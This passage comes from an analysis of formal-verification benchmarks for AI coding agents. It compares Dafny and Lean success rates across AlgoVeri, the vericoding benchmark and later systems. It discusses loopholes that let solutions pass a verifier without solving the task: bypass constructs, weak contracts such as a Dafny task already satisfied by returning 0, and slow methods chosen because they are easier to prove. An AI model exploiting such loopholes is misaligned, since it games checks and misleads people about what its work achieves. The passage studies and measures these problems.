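| Medium | 100 | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

The tests removed 57% of the verified solutions to easy problems and 88% of those to medium ones. These losses are much larger than those AlgoVeri's judge caused for most models, but loopholes are unlikely to explain them. AxDafny had already rejected known bypass constructs and missing contract clauses at every attempt, and Breen and colleagues report no wrong answers. However, a program that times out on a test gives no answer to check, so some errors may have gone unseen.

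The researchers give two reasons for the failures. The contracts specify the right answer but generally not how quickly the program must find it, so an agent can choose a slow method that is easier to prove correct. Dafny's translation into Python also adds overhead, especially for sets and maps, even after they replaced some of the slow components, so a good algorithm could still fail. Dafny can also produce Java and C++, so running the same solutions in a faster language would help separate the two causes.

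The 43 easy and 46 medium solutions that failed the tests still have valid proofs that they meet their contracts. Counting them as successes overstates how often AxDafny produced a usable competition entry, but the test failures are no reason to doubt how often it produced a program that meets its contract.

### Easy tasks and inflated rates

Zhao and colleagues claim that easy tasks inflated earlier success rates, such as the 82% in Dafny that Bursuc and colleagues reported. That is a separate problem from loopholes, and a loophole filter should not remove a model's success on an easy task that it solved without one.

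AlgoVeri's paired rates help break down the 42-point gap in Dafny between the earlier benchmark's 82% and Gemini's filtered 40%. About 15 points come from counting tasks solved by any of nine models instead of those solved by the best single model. Another 16 are Gemini successes that AlgoVeri's judge removed. That leaves about 12 points for everything else, including the harder tasks, the different models and the number of attempts. Gemini 3 Flash was newer than the models in the earlier benchmark and had more chances to repair its work, so the harder tasks may account for more than 12 points, though still only part of the gap.

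In Lean, how the two benchmarks compare depends on the number of attempts. GPT-OSS produced solutions that Lean accepted for 26% of the AlgoVeri tasks in ten attempts, but for only about 13% in a single attempt. The best single model in the vericoding benchmark reached 18%. After filtering by the judge, the two GPT-OSS rates fell to 14% and 7%.

The mix of tasks also affects Lean scores. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the nine models in the original vericoding study together solved 12.9% of the Lean tasks from one source, 25.4% from another and 44.2% from a third.

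Zhao and colleagues illustrate easy tasks with an example that is really a case of weak specification. In the vericoding benchmark's Dafny version of the longest increasing subsequence problem, the result only has to lie between 0 and the length of the array. The function body in the task file, as they print it, already returns 0, so Dafny should accept the file before a model changes anything. The Lean version requires the correct length. Replacing the Dafny contract with AlgoVeri's would make the task harder and also close a loophole, which is one reason the two effects are difficult to separate.

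*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) reports solving 65 of the 77 AlgoVeri tasks, compared with an earlier best of 31. The 31 matches Gemini's filtered Dafny score, so the comparison is fair only if the 65 solutions passed a similar judge. If they only passed the verifier, the right baseline is 43.

*Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Lean system had solved 76 of the 77 tasks by October 2026. The system's own judge rejects programs that ignore the requested algorithm or run too slowly, and sends them back for revision. Only one task remains unsolved, so removing this filter could raise the score by at most one task. The result also shows that at least 76 of the Lean contracts can be satisfied, which was not obvious because the benchmark was published without reference programs.
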